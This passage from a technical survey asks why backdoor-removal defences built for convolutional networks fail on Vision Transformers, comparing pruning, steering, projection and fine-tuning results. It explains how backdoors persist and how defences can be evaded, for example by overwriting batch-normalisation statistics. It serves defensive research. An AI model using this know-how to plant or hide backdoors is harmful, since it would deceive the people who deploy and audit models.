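ANP might not work as well there. On a five-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, Wu and Wang reduced the ASR from 100% to 1.93% by deleting 560 of 2,000 neurons, but clean accuracy fell by about four points. On a small CNN for the same digits, deleting only two of the 48 convolutional neurons was enough to reduce the ASR to 0.43%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points. When they restricted ANP to the fully connected layer of that CNN, it deleted 150 of 512 neurons, the ASR was still 4.42%, and clean accuracy fell by almost seven points. They suspect that the neurons most involved in a simple trigger are in the early, convolutional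 layers.

This supports a milder version of the explanation, that ANP works without convolutions but works better with them. ANP also has more masks to learn in a Vision Transformer. The MLPs of ViT-B/16 have 36,864 hidden units in all, nearly eight times as many as ResNet-18 has neurons, and the defender may have no more clean images to learn the masks from.

### EP and BNP: two populations in one channel

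Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), examined the values that a channel produces before the activation function. For each image they took the largest value anywhere on the channel's map. Over many clean images these values roughly follow a normal distribution. In a backdoor channel, the triggered images form a second normal distribution some distance from the first, so that the poisoned training set as a whole follows

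$$(1-\rho)\,N(\mu,\sigma^2)+\rho\,N(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance on clean images, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are those on triggered ones. In other channels the two distributions nearly coincide.

Entropy-based pruning (EP) is for a defender who has the poisoned training set. The defender trains a network on it, passes the images through the network, and rescales each channel's values to a variance of 1. The defender then computes each channel's differential entropy, $-\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$, where $p$ is the density of the channel's rescaled values. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so a channel whose values form two populations has lower entropy than one whose values are normally distributed. EP deletes channels whose entropy is more than $u$ standard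 deviations below the average of their layer, with $u$ set to 3 on CIFAR-10.

Pruning by batch normalisation statistics (BNP) is for a defender who has only the finished network and some clean images. During training, batch normalisation recorded the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of each channel over clean and poisoned images together. The defender measures $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on clean images alone and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

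$$D=\log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and the trigger moves the mean to 5. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the recorded mean is 0.5 and the recorded variance is 3.25, so $D$ is about 0.28. $D$ is close to zero for a channel that does not respond to the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the backdoor channel's $D$ drops to 0.012, which is much harder to tell from noise. BNP deletes the channels whose $D$ is unusually high for their layer.

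These methods are very precise on ResNet-18. Zheng and colleagues had to delete two channels with EP, three with BNP or four with ANP to bring the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 below 10%. BNP could remove several backdoors with as few as ten clean images.

EP depends only slightly on convolution. It takes the maximum over the positions of a channel's map, and a defender could take the maximum over tokens instead. EP computes the mean and standard deviation for rescaling from the images themselves, so the published method needs no stored statistics.

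BNP does need stored averages of how each coordinate behaved during training on the poisoned images, and layer normalisation keeps none because it works on one token at a time. The defender of a ViT can therefore measure each coordinate on clean images but has nothing to compare the result with. Passing the poisoned training set through the network would supply the missing averages, but a company that bought a finished model doesn't have that set, and a company that does have it can use EP. The trained model does keep layer normalisation's learned scale and shift, but these are not averages of the network's activations.

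Zheng and colleagues point out that even in a CNN, an attacker could overwrite the stored statistics with clean ones and adjust the scale and shift to compensate. The network's predictions would stay the same, and BNP would find no mismatch.

### CLP: the channels that amplify most

The same four researchers also devised a defence that needs no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a channel which detects a small trigger must react strongly to a small change in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures the strongest possible reaction: if the constant is $L$, moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Ld$. For the function $F_k^{(l)}$ that leads from the image to channel $k$ of layer $l$, they use the bound

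$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\ \le\ \|w_k^{(l)}\|\,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\|W^{(i)}\|$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the weights of the channel and $\|W^{(i)}\|$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, the most by which that layer can stretch any input. All channels in a layer share the product on the right, so Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) compares only the first factor. It deletes every channel whose norm exceeds the layer's average by more than $u$ standard deviations.

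CLP treats a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one linear layer. It multiplies each channel's weights by the channel's learned scale and divides them by its stored standard deviation. For example, a layer might have 64 channels whose filters all have norm 1. If the scale and stored standard deviation are both 1 in 63 of them, their combined norms remain 1. If the last channel has a scale of 1.5 and a stored standard deviation of 0.5, its combined norm is 3. The combined norms then have a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25 across the layer. With $u=3$ the threshold is about 1.78, so CLP deletes the last channel, which the filter norms alone would not have distinguished from the others.

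Against seven attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, CLP cut the mean ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. It ran in under three seconds on an ordinary processor. The best value of $u$ varied even among CNNs. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value did not work on the other architectures.

The product is a problem in a ViT because each factor has to be a fixed number that the defender can compute from the model's weights. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that no such number exists for standard dot-product attention if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The attention weights depend on the tokens themselves, so a small change in one token shifts those weights, and the larger the tokens are, the more that shift can change the result.

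The theorem does not rule out a finite constant in practice, because real inputs are bounded and attention has a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains. A ViT also normalises its tokens before each attention step, which limits a vector of 768 numbers to a length of about 28 before the learned scale and shift. But the finite bounds can be very loose, since they grow with the size of the input and the number of tokens, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives tighter bounds, but they depend on the attention pattern of each image, and its experiment used 5,000 ImageNet images on a large ViT. A defender who used these bounds would lose CLP's main advantage, which is that it needs no data.

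CLP also never computes the product, because the product cancels when CLP compares channels in the same layer. A defender can therefore score each row of an MLP's weight matrix by its Euclidean norm, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* includes a version of CLP that does this on the adapter. The ranking is easy to compute, but without the bound there is much less theoretical reason to trust it. It is less clear how to score the query and key weights, which affect the output only through the attention pattern.

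### Which parts are indispensable

BNP's method requires batch normalisation. Wu and colleagues say that ANP and EP need it too, but only a common way of implementing them does, and a defender could write both without it.

| Defence | What it compares | Convolutional part in the original | Substitute in a ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Average activation on clean images | Channels of the last convolutional layer | Hidden units of an MLP |
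| ANP | Harm done by small changes to a neuron | Scale and shift of batch normalisation | Weights and biases of MLP units |
| EP | Entropy of responses to the poisoned set | Maximum over a channel's map | Maximum over tokens |
| BNP | Stored statistics and clean statistics | Stored mean and standard deviation | None |
| CLP | Size of a channel's weights | Filters merged with batch normalisation | Rows of MLP matrices; unclear for attention |

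This explanation is strongest when researchers run published code without changes. All five defences then rely on parts that a ViT doesn't have, which explains why they fail without any theory about the backdoor itself.

### What the explanation predicts

If missing parts fully explained the failures, defences that use neither channels nor batch normalisation, such as plain fine-tuning, would work about as well on a ViT as on a CNN. Adapting Fine-Pruning, ANP, EP and CLP to the parts of a ViT should also make them largely effective again, though BNP should remain unusable. Few people have tried such adaptations. Dunnett and colleagues note the lack of pruning defences made for ViTs, and their own first attempt, which masks embedding dimensions, worked against two of three attacks.

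Testing defences on ConvNeXt, the CNN with layer normalisation, can separate the effects of the two kinds of missing part. BNP and any version of ANP or EP that relies on batch normalisation layers should be as useless on ConvNeXt as on a ViT, while Fine-Pruning should still run. If a defence works on ConvNeXt but fails on a ViT, the lack of batch normalisation cannot be the reason.

However, this explanation covers only defences that cannot run, not those that run and fail. *PASTA* rules out Fine-Pruning because there is no convolutional layer to prune. The resulting empty cell in its table does not show that the backdoor would have resisted pruning. Missing parts also cannot explain the failure of Trap and Replace, which ran in full on ViT-B/16.

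A pruning defence that loops over a network's convolutional layers may find only one in a ViT, because programmers often implement the map from patches to tokens as a convolution. The defence would then prune that layer or nothing, finish without an error and return a model whose backdoor may be intact. A benchmark would record that the defence ran and failed, although it never examined the 12 transformer layers.

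A defence rewritten for ViTs also still depends on its original premise. Zheng and colleagues first assume that a backdoored network contains some neurons whose removal weakens the backdoor, and they call this a prerequisite for every pruning defence. The evidence they cite comes from CNNs. If a ViT spreads the backdoor over many units, a rewritten defence could have every part it needs and still find no small set of units to delete.

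## Second explanation: a Vision Transformer represents the trigger differently

According to the second explanation, pruning defences assume that individual neurons represent the trigger, which is wrong for ViTs. A ViT would instead represent the trigger as a direction in the residual stream, meaning a particular mixture of the stream's 768 coordinates.

### Directions and neurons

A direction is a list of 768 numbers, $r$, scaled to length 1. If $x$ is a token's vector, the dot product $r\cdot x$ measures how much the token contains of the feature that $r$ represents. Karayalçin and colleagues argue that searching for a set of backdoor neurons is less principled in a transformer, because features in the residual stream need not line up with its coordinates.

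In a ViT, each attention step and each MLP normalises a token and then multiplies it by a matrix, so it can pick out any direction in the residual stream as easily as any single coordinate. PreAct-ResNet18 instead applies ReLU to every channel separately before each convolution, so a feature with its own channel can switch on and off without disturbing the others. So there is reason to expect a trigger to get its own channel in the CNN, but not its own coordinate in the ViT's residual stream.

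Suppose a trigger direction $r$ is a unit vector spread evenly over the 768 coordinates, so each entry is $\pm 1/\sqrt{768}$, or about $\pm 0.036$. If a pruning defence sets 77 coordinates to zero, a later layer that computes $r\cdot x$ still receives 691/768 of the signal, or 90%. Choosing a different 77 doesn't help, since all the coordinates contribute equally, and deleting many more would damage every other feature in the stream. Projecting the direction out, which replaces $x$ with $x-(r\cdot x)\,r$, removes the whole signal and leaves the other 767 dimensions unchanged.

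The assumption that a trigger direction is spread evenly across coordinates is extreme. In a direction drawn at random, some entries are much larger than others, and deleting the largest 77 would remove about 44% of the signal. If a trigger direction had nearly all its length in ten coordinates, deleting those ten would work almost as well as projection. Karayalçin and colleagues do not measure how their directions are spread. Dunnett and colleagues' first attempt at pruning a ViT masked exactly these coordinates and worked against two of three attacks, which would be surprising if every trigger were spread evenly.

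The argument is also weaker inside the MLPs. GELU acts on each of the 3,072 hidden units separately, so a hidden unit is much like a channel in a CNN and is a sensible thing to prune. Pruning could still fail if many units across many layers each added a small part of the trigger direction to the residual stream.

### Removing the direction from 33 models

Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether such a direction controls the backdoor, using ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench. They took pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger added, and recorded the activations of both at each layer $l$. The direction is the average difference:

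$$r^l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x^l_{i,\text{triggered}}-x^l_{i,\text{clean}}\right)$$

They computed it once for the class token alone (768 numbers) and once for all 197 tokens joined end to end (151,296 numbers).

Any two sets of images will differ in their average activations, so finding a difference does not show that it affects the prediction. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this with activation steering. They added the difference vector to the activations of clean images partway through the network and counted how many the model then assigned to the target class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and counted how many returned to their true class. For the summary figures, they used the layer where the combined effect rose most from the previous layer.

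Across the 33 models with an initial ASR of at least 90%, adding the all-token vector sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class. Subtracting it raised recovered accuracy from 2.1% to 53.8%. The class-token vector had weaker effects, with corresponding figures of 67.6% and 21.3%. Steering results depend heavily on settings such as the strength of the change, which Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune.

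Their second test changes the weights permanently. Every attention step and MLP ends with a matrix $W$ that writes its output into the residual stream. With $r$ scaled to length 1, they replaced each of these matrices, and the one that first turns patches into tokens, with

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-r\,r^{T}W$$

The term $r\,r^{T}W$ is the part of the matrix's output that lies along $r$. Multiplying the new matrix by $r^T$ gives $r^{T}W-(r^{T}r)\,r^{T}W=0$, so the output of these matrices no longer has any component along $r$. Steering changes the activations at one layer by a fixed amount, while this edit acts on every token at every layer.

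| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovered accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 64.7% |

DER averages about 0.95 overall. Recovered accuracy stays below clean accuracy, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least partly to the trigger covering or distorting the image.

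The exception was the Blended overlay on CIFAR-100, where the edit lowered the ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9% at a poisoning rate of 5%. The ASR of every other attack fell below 5%, yet the dataset's average was 15.9%, so the other Blended models on CIFAR-100 must also have kept a high ASR. A single direction might not fully capture an overlay that looks different in every patch, but the edit did remove the same overlay on CIFAR-10.

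Some of the damage from the edit barely shows in the clean accuracy figures, because losing a whole class on CIFAR-100 lowers clean accuracy by only one percentage point. The paper's appendix also reports recall, apparently for the target class, which is the share of that class's ordinary images that the model still recognises. On CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the edit lowered recall from 90% to zero for TrojanNN, a patch trigger that the attacker optimises to excite chosen neurons, and from 75% to 14% for the WaNet warp. A model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero whether or not it still detects the trigger. In the traffic-sign example, such a repair would disable the sticker but also stop the car from recognising speed-limit signs.

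Part of the result holds despite this problem. With BadNets on CIFAR-100 at the same rate, the ASR fell from 78.7% to zero, while recall fell only from 91% to 70%. On CIFAR-10, losing the whole target class would lower clean accuracy by about ten points, but the average drop was 1.5 points. But in some models, the direction evidently mixes the trigger with the target class. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports a similar overlap in language models, where projecting out a backdoor direction also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests.

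The edit is useful for diagnosis but not as a defence, because computing $r$ requires the trigger. A company that had the trigger could instead fine-tune the model on stickered stop signs with correct labels. The experiment does show that a small change to the weights is enough to remove the backdoor from most of these ViTs, so the difficulty lies in finding that change.

### Where the trigger sits in the network

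Karayalçin and colleagues also steered at one layer at a time to trace how the trigger's signal travels. With static triggers such as the BadNets patch and the Blended overlay, adding the all-token vector worked best in the earliest layers, where adding the class-token vector had almost no effect. At first, therefore, each patch token holds its own piece of the trigger. One patch contains the cartoon cat's ear and another its bow, and the model needs a different feature to detect each.

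The class-token vector begins to work at a later layer, and its effect usually rises sharply over two or three layers. By then, attention has carried the signal to the class token, which decides the prediction. This happens earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP (which slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image). Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that these faint changes look similar everywhere, so the model can detect them in each token without knowing its position. The Blended overlay behaves like a patch trigger even though it covers the whole image, so the split between earlier and later triggers does not exactly match the split between distributed and patch triggers.

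For each attack, the pattern was similar across datasets and poisoning rates. With SSBA, for example, the class-token vector began to raise the attack success rate at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two datasets.

To see whether the pattern held beyond ViT-B/16, Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-S, a smaller ViT, and Swin-S on Tiny ImageNet with a poisoning rate of 10%. Swin-S has no class token, so they used the average over all tokens instead. With BadNets, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, while steering the class token or the average worked only in the last few. With WaNet, steering all tokens began to work a few layers in, and steering the class token or the average began to work around the middle. Two attacks on one dataset are a limited check, but the order was the same as in ViT-B/16.

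### Convolutional networks have trigger directions too

A trigger direction in ViTs can explain the gap only if CNNs lack one, and Karayalçin and colleagues tested no CNNs. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same experiment on two CNNs, PreAct-ResNet18 and PreAct-ResNet34. They recorded the activations of 100 pairs of clean and triggered images at five points in each network, then subtracted the average difference within pairs from the activations of triggered images. They tested seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, using CIFAR-10 for both networks and also GTSRB for PreAct-ResNet18, for a total of 21 settings.

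It worked well. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the smaller network's recovered accuracy rose from 5.27% to 91.66%, close to its clean accuracy of 91.84%. In 10 of the 21 settings, the best of the five points brought recovered accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The largest shortfall was 13 percentage points, for an attack on GTSRB that generates a different trigger for each image.

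On CIFAR-10, the best result for each attack averages 88% on PreAct-ResNet18, while all-token steering in the ViTs recovered 70.6%. The comparison isn't matched, because Ahlers and colleagues could pick the best point for each attack and used only the highest poisoning rate. But these figures give no evidence that the direction is weaker in a CNN.

Even the order of the layers is similar. In the CNNs, subtracting the direction removed BadNets and Blended best at early points. For WaNet on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, recovered accuracy was only 13% and 7% at the first two points, then reached 90% at the third. Ahlers and colleagues found that the best depth depended mainly on the attack and much less on the dataset or the network. The early separation between static and subtle triggers therefore looks like a property of the triggers, and only the later transfer to a class token is specific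 to ViTs.

Ahlers and colleagues also built a prediction-time defence that works even when the trigger is unknown. It estimates the direction from 100 clean images and incoming images flagged by a separate detector. After ten flagged images, recovered accuracy was between 42% and 89%, depending on the setting. They have tested the defence only on CNNs.

Adding the direction also works in CNNs. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, computed the average difference in a ResNet-18 backdoored with BadNets and moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

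Both kinds of network have a direction that controls the backdoor, so the simple form of the second explanation is wrong. They may differ in how that direction is spread over individual units. When a single channel carries the backdoor, the direction has only one nonzero coordinate, and pruning the channel is the same as projecting out the direction.

There is good evidence of such concentration in CNNs. Zheng and colleagues disabled BadNets in ResNet-18 by deleting only a few channels. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) examined the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 under six attacks, including warps and image-specific triggers. Most triggered images produced similar values on the 3% of neurons most important to the backdoor, whatever else the images showed, so they lay close to a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of activations.

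Wang and colleagues turned this into a defence that searches for both a trigger and a small mask $m$ of neurons. If $a$ is the vector of activations and $t$ a fixed pattern, the hyperplane consists of all $a$ for which $m\odot a=m\odot t$, which fixes the masked neurons and leaves the others free. Using ten clean images per class, the defence reverses the sign of the masked neurons' activations, which lowered the average ASR to 0.26% while barely reducing clean accuracy. The backdoor in these CNNs was thus linear and tied to a small set of neurons. However, the search assumes that the set is small because it limits the size of the mask, so it could miss a direction spread over a whole residual stream.

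CNN backdoors also vary in how concentrated they are, so defences that look for a few conspicuous neurons can fail on CNNs as well as transformers. *BAN* (2024) found that defences of this type rely too much on prominent backdoor features, which may not identify simpler triggers that act directly on the pixels.

The corresponding measurement is missing for ViTs. A researcher could take the directions that Karayalçin and colleagues computed, delete coordinates one by one, starting with the largest entries, and record how many deletions it takes for the ASR to collapse. If a few were enough, as in ResNet-18, the second explanation would largely fail. If it took hundreds, pruning coordinates would be hopeless even for a defender who knew the trigger perfectly. The hidden units of the MLPs would need a separate test.

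Even a clear result would apply only to defences that look for the neurons responsible for the backdoor. Trap and Replace, which also failed on ViT-B/16, does not search for neurons.

### Adversarial perturbations and the target class

Some defences rely instead on how backdoored CNNs respond to adversarial perturbations, which also involves how these networks represent the trigger. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within a set limit. Untargeted PGD succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class.

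Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) computed such perturbations for clean CIFAR-10 images in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. In a CNN without a backdoor, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the classes. In backdoored CNNs, more than 40% fell into the target class, although the images had no trigger and the procedure did not favour any class. They suspect that backdoor neurons are especially easy to activate, so the perturbation activates them first.

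This gives the defender a substitute for the unknown trigger. Mu and colleagues perturbed clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the network on them. This works similarly to training on correctly labelled triggered images. With 5% of the clean training images, it cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1.09%, while clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, extended the defence and compared the images' features inside the CNN. With BadNets, the features of perturbed images were on average 0.97 away from those of triggered images, and 2.09 away from those of perturbed images computed for a clean network. They also proved that, in a linear classifier under certain assumptions, a large part of the perturbation points along the trigger pattern.

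Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the test on ViTs, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of perturbed clean images that the model assigned to the target class at a poisoning rate of 10%. The last row gives the share expected if the images were spread evenly over the wrong classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
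| BadNets | 19.6% | 7.6% | not tested |
| TrojanNN | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended | 19.5% | 0.2% | not tested |
| SSBA | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| WaNet | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| BPP | 20.5% | 41.5% | not tested |
| Even spread | 11.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the target class drew more than an even share of images under every attack, and its share under WaNet came close to the 40% that Mu and colleagues found in CNNs. On CIFAR-100, the drift was strong only for BPP. Under BadNets and WaNet, the target class still drew more than an even share, but other classes drew about as many images, so a defender could not have identified it. A defence that relies on this drift would have a much weaker signal on most of the CIFAR-100 models.

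Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the drift occurs mostly in datasets with few classes. The number of classes probably matters, but it can't be the only factor. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SSBA drew 69.5% of the images, though only 3.8% when the poisoning rate was 5%. Mu and colleagues also found the drift in CNNs trained on GTSRB, which has 43 classes.

The kind of trigger also matters. Karayalçin and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the trigger direction with the change each perturbation caused in the class token. For CIFAR-100 images that ended up in the target class, the average in a middle layer was 0.68 with WaNet and 0.80 with BPP, but only 0.05 with BadNets. A change of 8/255 per pixel is enough to imitate a slight warp but too small to produce a yellow square. The CNN studies often limited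 the total change instead, which allows large changes to a few pixels. However, Niu and colleagues report the same drift with a per-pixel limit.

The reverse experiment, which started from triggered CIFAR-100 images, gave more uniform results. At a poisoning rate of 10%, PGD returned 21% to 32% of the images to their original class for six of the seven attacks. In the later layers, the perturbations pointed strongly against the trigger direction, even for most images that ended in some other class. PGD evidently had to undo the backdoor's signal before it could change the prediction.

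The CNN evidence is contradictory. Abad, Franch and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, nearly the same network and the same dataset as Mu and colleagues used. The target class was among the least common results. With WaNet, it received 1.03% of the images, compared with 37.6% for the ViT. Their networks started from ImageNet weights and trained for at most 20 further passes over the data. Clean accuracy was about 79%, against 94% for the CNNs of Mu and colleagues, and the WaNet trigger worked on only 60% of images. Mu and colleagues also chose the perturbation settings separately for each attack. Any of these differences, none of which is between a CNN and a ViT, could change which classes the perturbed images are assigned to.

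## Third explanation: training, tuning and test conditions produce much of the gap

Training may explain why the two CNN studies of adversarial perturbations disagreed. The third explanation attributes much of the gap between CNNs and ViTs to training as well, along with defence settings chosen for CNNs and attacks that never worked. No single paper seems to argue this view in full, so the case for it requires some inference from results published for other purposes.

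### Different starting points

In BackdoorBench, the ViT and the main CNN, PreAct-ResNet18, almost certainly started from different weights. The ViT was nearly 14 points more accurate on CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 training images. ViTs trained from scratch without strong regularisation are less accurate than ResNets even on the much larger ImageNet. This ViT was therefore probably pretrained on ImageNet, while PreAct-ResNet18 probably was not. Wu and colleagues write only that they used "the basic training setting for each model". Neither their main text nor the code's README lists which networks started from pretrained weights.

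Doan and colleagues gave all their networks the same pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k collection before poisoning them. On Tiny ImageNet, their ResNet18 with a patch backdoor reached 68.67% clean accuracy, about 11 points above the clean PreAct-ResNet18 in BackdoorBench. BiT, a CNN designed for large-scale pretraining, reached 80.99%, and the ViT 86.46%. The ViT's lead over a CNN is 19 points in BackdoorBench, but about 5 points over BiT, which had comparable pretraining. The patch trigger worked on 96 to 98% of images in all three networks, so pretraining did not protect the CNNs. This comparison did not test any defences.

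Image size probably differs too, so two networks trained on the same poisoned dataset can have rather different triggers to learn. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide and contains only four patches of 16 × 16 pixels, whereas a pretrained ViT-B/16 normally takes 196, so researchers usually enlarge each image to 224 pixels. The example command in the BackdoorBench README puts a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of a 32-pixel image, where a single 3 × 3 filter of the CNN can cover it exactly. Enlarged seven times, the square is 21 pixels wide and touches four patches of the ViT. It fills the corner patch and covers a strip 5 pixels wide in two neighbours and a 5 × 5 corner of the fourth. Enlargement also smooths out noise that varies from pixel to pixel, such as the hidden text in SSBA.

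### Fine-tuning and NAD

A different starting point could matter most for fine-tuning, the simplest defence after training and a component of many others. Each step makes the update

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $L$ is the classification loss on the clean images and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The update contains no information about the trigger. It removes a backdoor only if the weights move far enough for the network to lose the association by accident.

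How far the weights move depends on the learning rate and the size of the gradient. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal (the gradient at the output) for the correct class is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Its size is 0.01 at $p=0.99$ and fifty times as large at $p=0.5$. A good fit could therefore produce the tiny error signal that Zhu, Wei and colleagues suspect.

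Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the original network, the student, to imitate a fine-tuned copy, the teacher. The student has to classify the clean images correctly and match the teacher's attention maps. These maps are unrelated to self-attention in a ViT. At each position in a CNN layer, the map adds up the squared values of all channels, which shows where the layer responds most strongly. The student minimises

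$$L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{A^{l}_{T}}{\|A^{l}_{T}\|}-\frac{A^{l}_{S}}{\|A^{l}_{S}\|}\right\|$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss, $A^l_T$ and $A^l_S$ are the maps of teacher and student at layer $l$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of imitation. If fine-tuning leaves the teacher backdoored, the student has a poor model to imitate.

Wu and colleagues found evidence that a backdoor is protected from fine-tuning when the network already fits the clean images well. They fine-tuned PreAct-ResNet18 on 5% of the training images, all clean, after an LC attack on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning hardly changed how the neurons responded to triggered images when the poisoning rate was 5%, but changed their responses a great deal when it was 10%. Before fine-tuning, the network poisoned at 5% classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for the network poisoned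 at 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network poisoned at 5% had almost nothing left to learn from those images.

The LC attack poisons only images of the target class, which makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. At the higher rate, which is the maximum for LC, the network therefore never sees an unaltered image of that class before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then supplies the first clean examples and corrects the association that the backdoor uses. This could explain some or all of the seven-point difference between 99% and 92%.

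Applied to a pretrained ViT, the argument predicts that clean fine-tuning will leave the backdoor in place, since such a model fits clean images very well. Wu and colleagues tested only the CNN. The closest test on a ViT comes from the supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, which introduces a defence called D3. D3 pushes selected weights away from their backdoored values as far as it can without raising the loss on clean images above a set limit. The supplement also gives results for plain fine-tuning, including the following attack success rates:

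| Network and dataset | BadNets before | BadNets after | Blended before | Blended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 59.25% | 5.09% | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 27.59% | 99.50% | 86.82% |
| ViT-B/16, Tiny ImageNet | 99.79% | 5.89% | 99.93% | 18.56% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the Blended backdoor from the ViT and almost none of it from the two CNNs, the opposite of what the argument from good fit predicts. The ViT's clean accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points.

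The rows are not directly comparable, because the datasets differ and the ViT's defender had 10% of the training images, twice the usual share. The experimenters also set the learning rate to 0.001 for the ViT, though it is unclear whether plain fine-tuning used that rate or only D3 did. Still, ordinary training on clean images can evidently remove a backdoor from a pretrained ViT. If it did so because of the adjusted settings, the result supports another part of the third explanation, that defences fail on ViTs because they have not been tuned for them.

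More elaborate fine-tuning lowered the ASR further. FT-SAM, by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, trains the network to tolerate the most harmful small change to its weights. On the same ViTs, it cut the ASR to 0.89% for BadNets and 12.35% for Blended. SAU, which fine-tunes on adversarial images, cut it to 0% and 6.52% but lowered clean accuracy by five to eight percentage points.

In the GTSRB experiments on PreAct-ResNet18, NAD's results largely followed those of fine-tuning, which produces its teacher model. Fine-tuning left the ASR at 100% for Blended and 99.10% for SSBA, and NAD left it at 100% and 99.39%. For BadNets, fine-tuning cut the ASR to 5.09% and NAD cut it to 0.63%.

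In *Context is the Key* (2024), fine-tuning on 1%, 10% or 100% of a clean dataset also weakened backdoors in ViTs that process images by following an example instead of classifying them. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor on simpler tasks such as erasing rain from photographs. These models are too different from classifiers for the numbers to carry over.

### Settings chosen for another network

Defences can be hard to tune even on the network they were designed for. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defence on PreAct-ResNet18, using CIFAR-10 with BadNets and Blended at a 5% poisoning rate. The setting mattered little for ABL and I-BAU. With NAD, too much weight on imitation badly damaged clean accuracy, but too little left the Blended backdoor working. The settings of the pruning defences ANP, CLP and EP strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy.

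These results all come from one CNN, so they do not measure how much a ViT would gain from retuning, but they make it unlikely that a default carried over from a CNN will suit a ViT. The D3 experiments used an ANP pruning threshold of 0.4 because it gave better results than the recommended 0.2. BackdoorBench also lets users search for the ANP threshold on the test data, which a real defender could not do. This makes the defence look more effective than it would be in practice.

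The same defence can give very different results in two CNN studies. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (D3) and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, both tested NAD and Fine-Pruning on GTSRB against a Blended attack at a 10% poisoning rate. The undefended ASR was about 100% in both studies. In the D3 experiments on PreAct-ResNet18, it was still 100% after either defence. On WRN-16-1, a small residual CNN, Zhu, Wang and colleagues reduced it to 7.46% with NAD and 12.51% with Fine-Pruning, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

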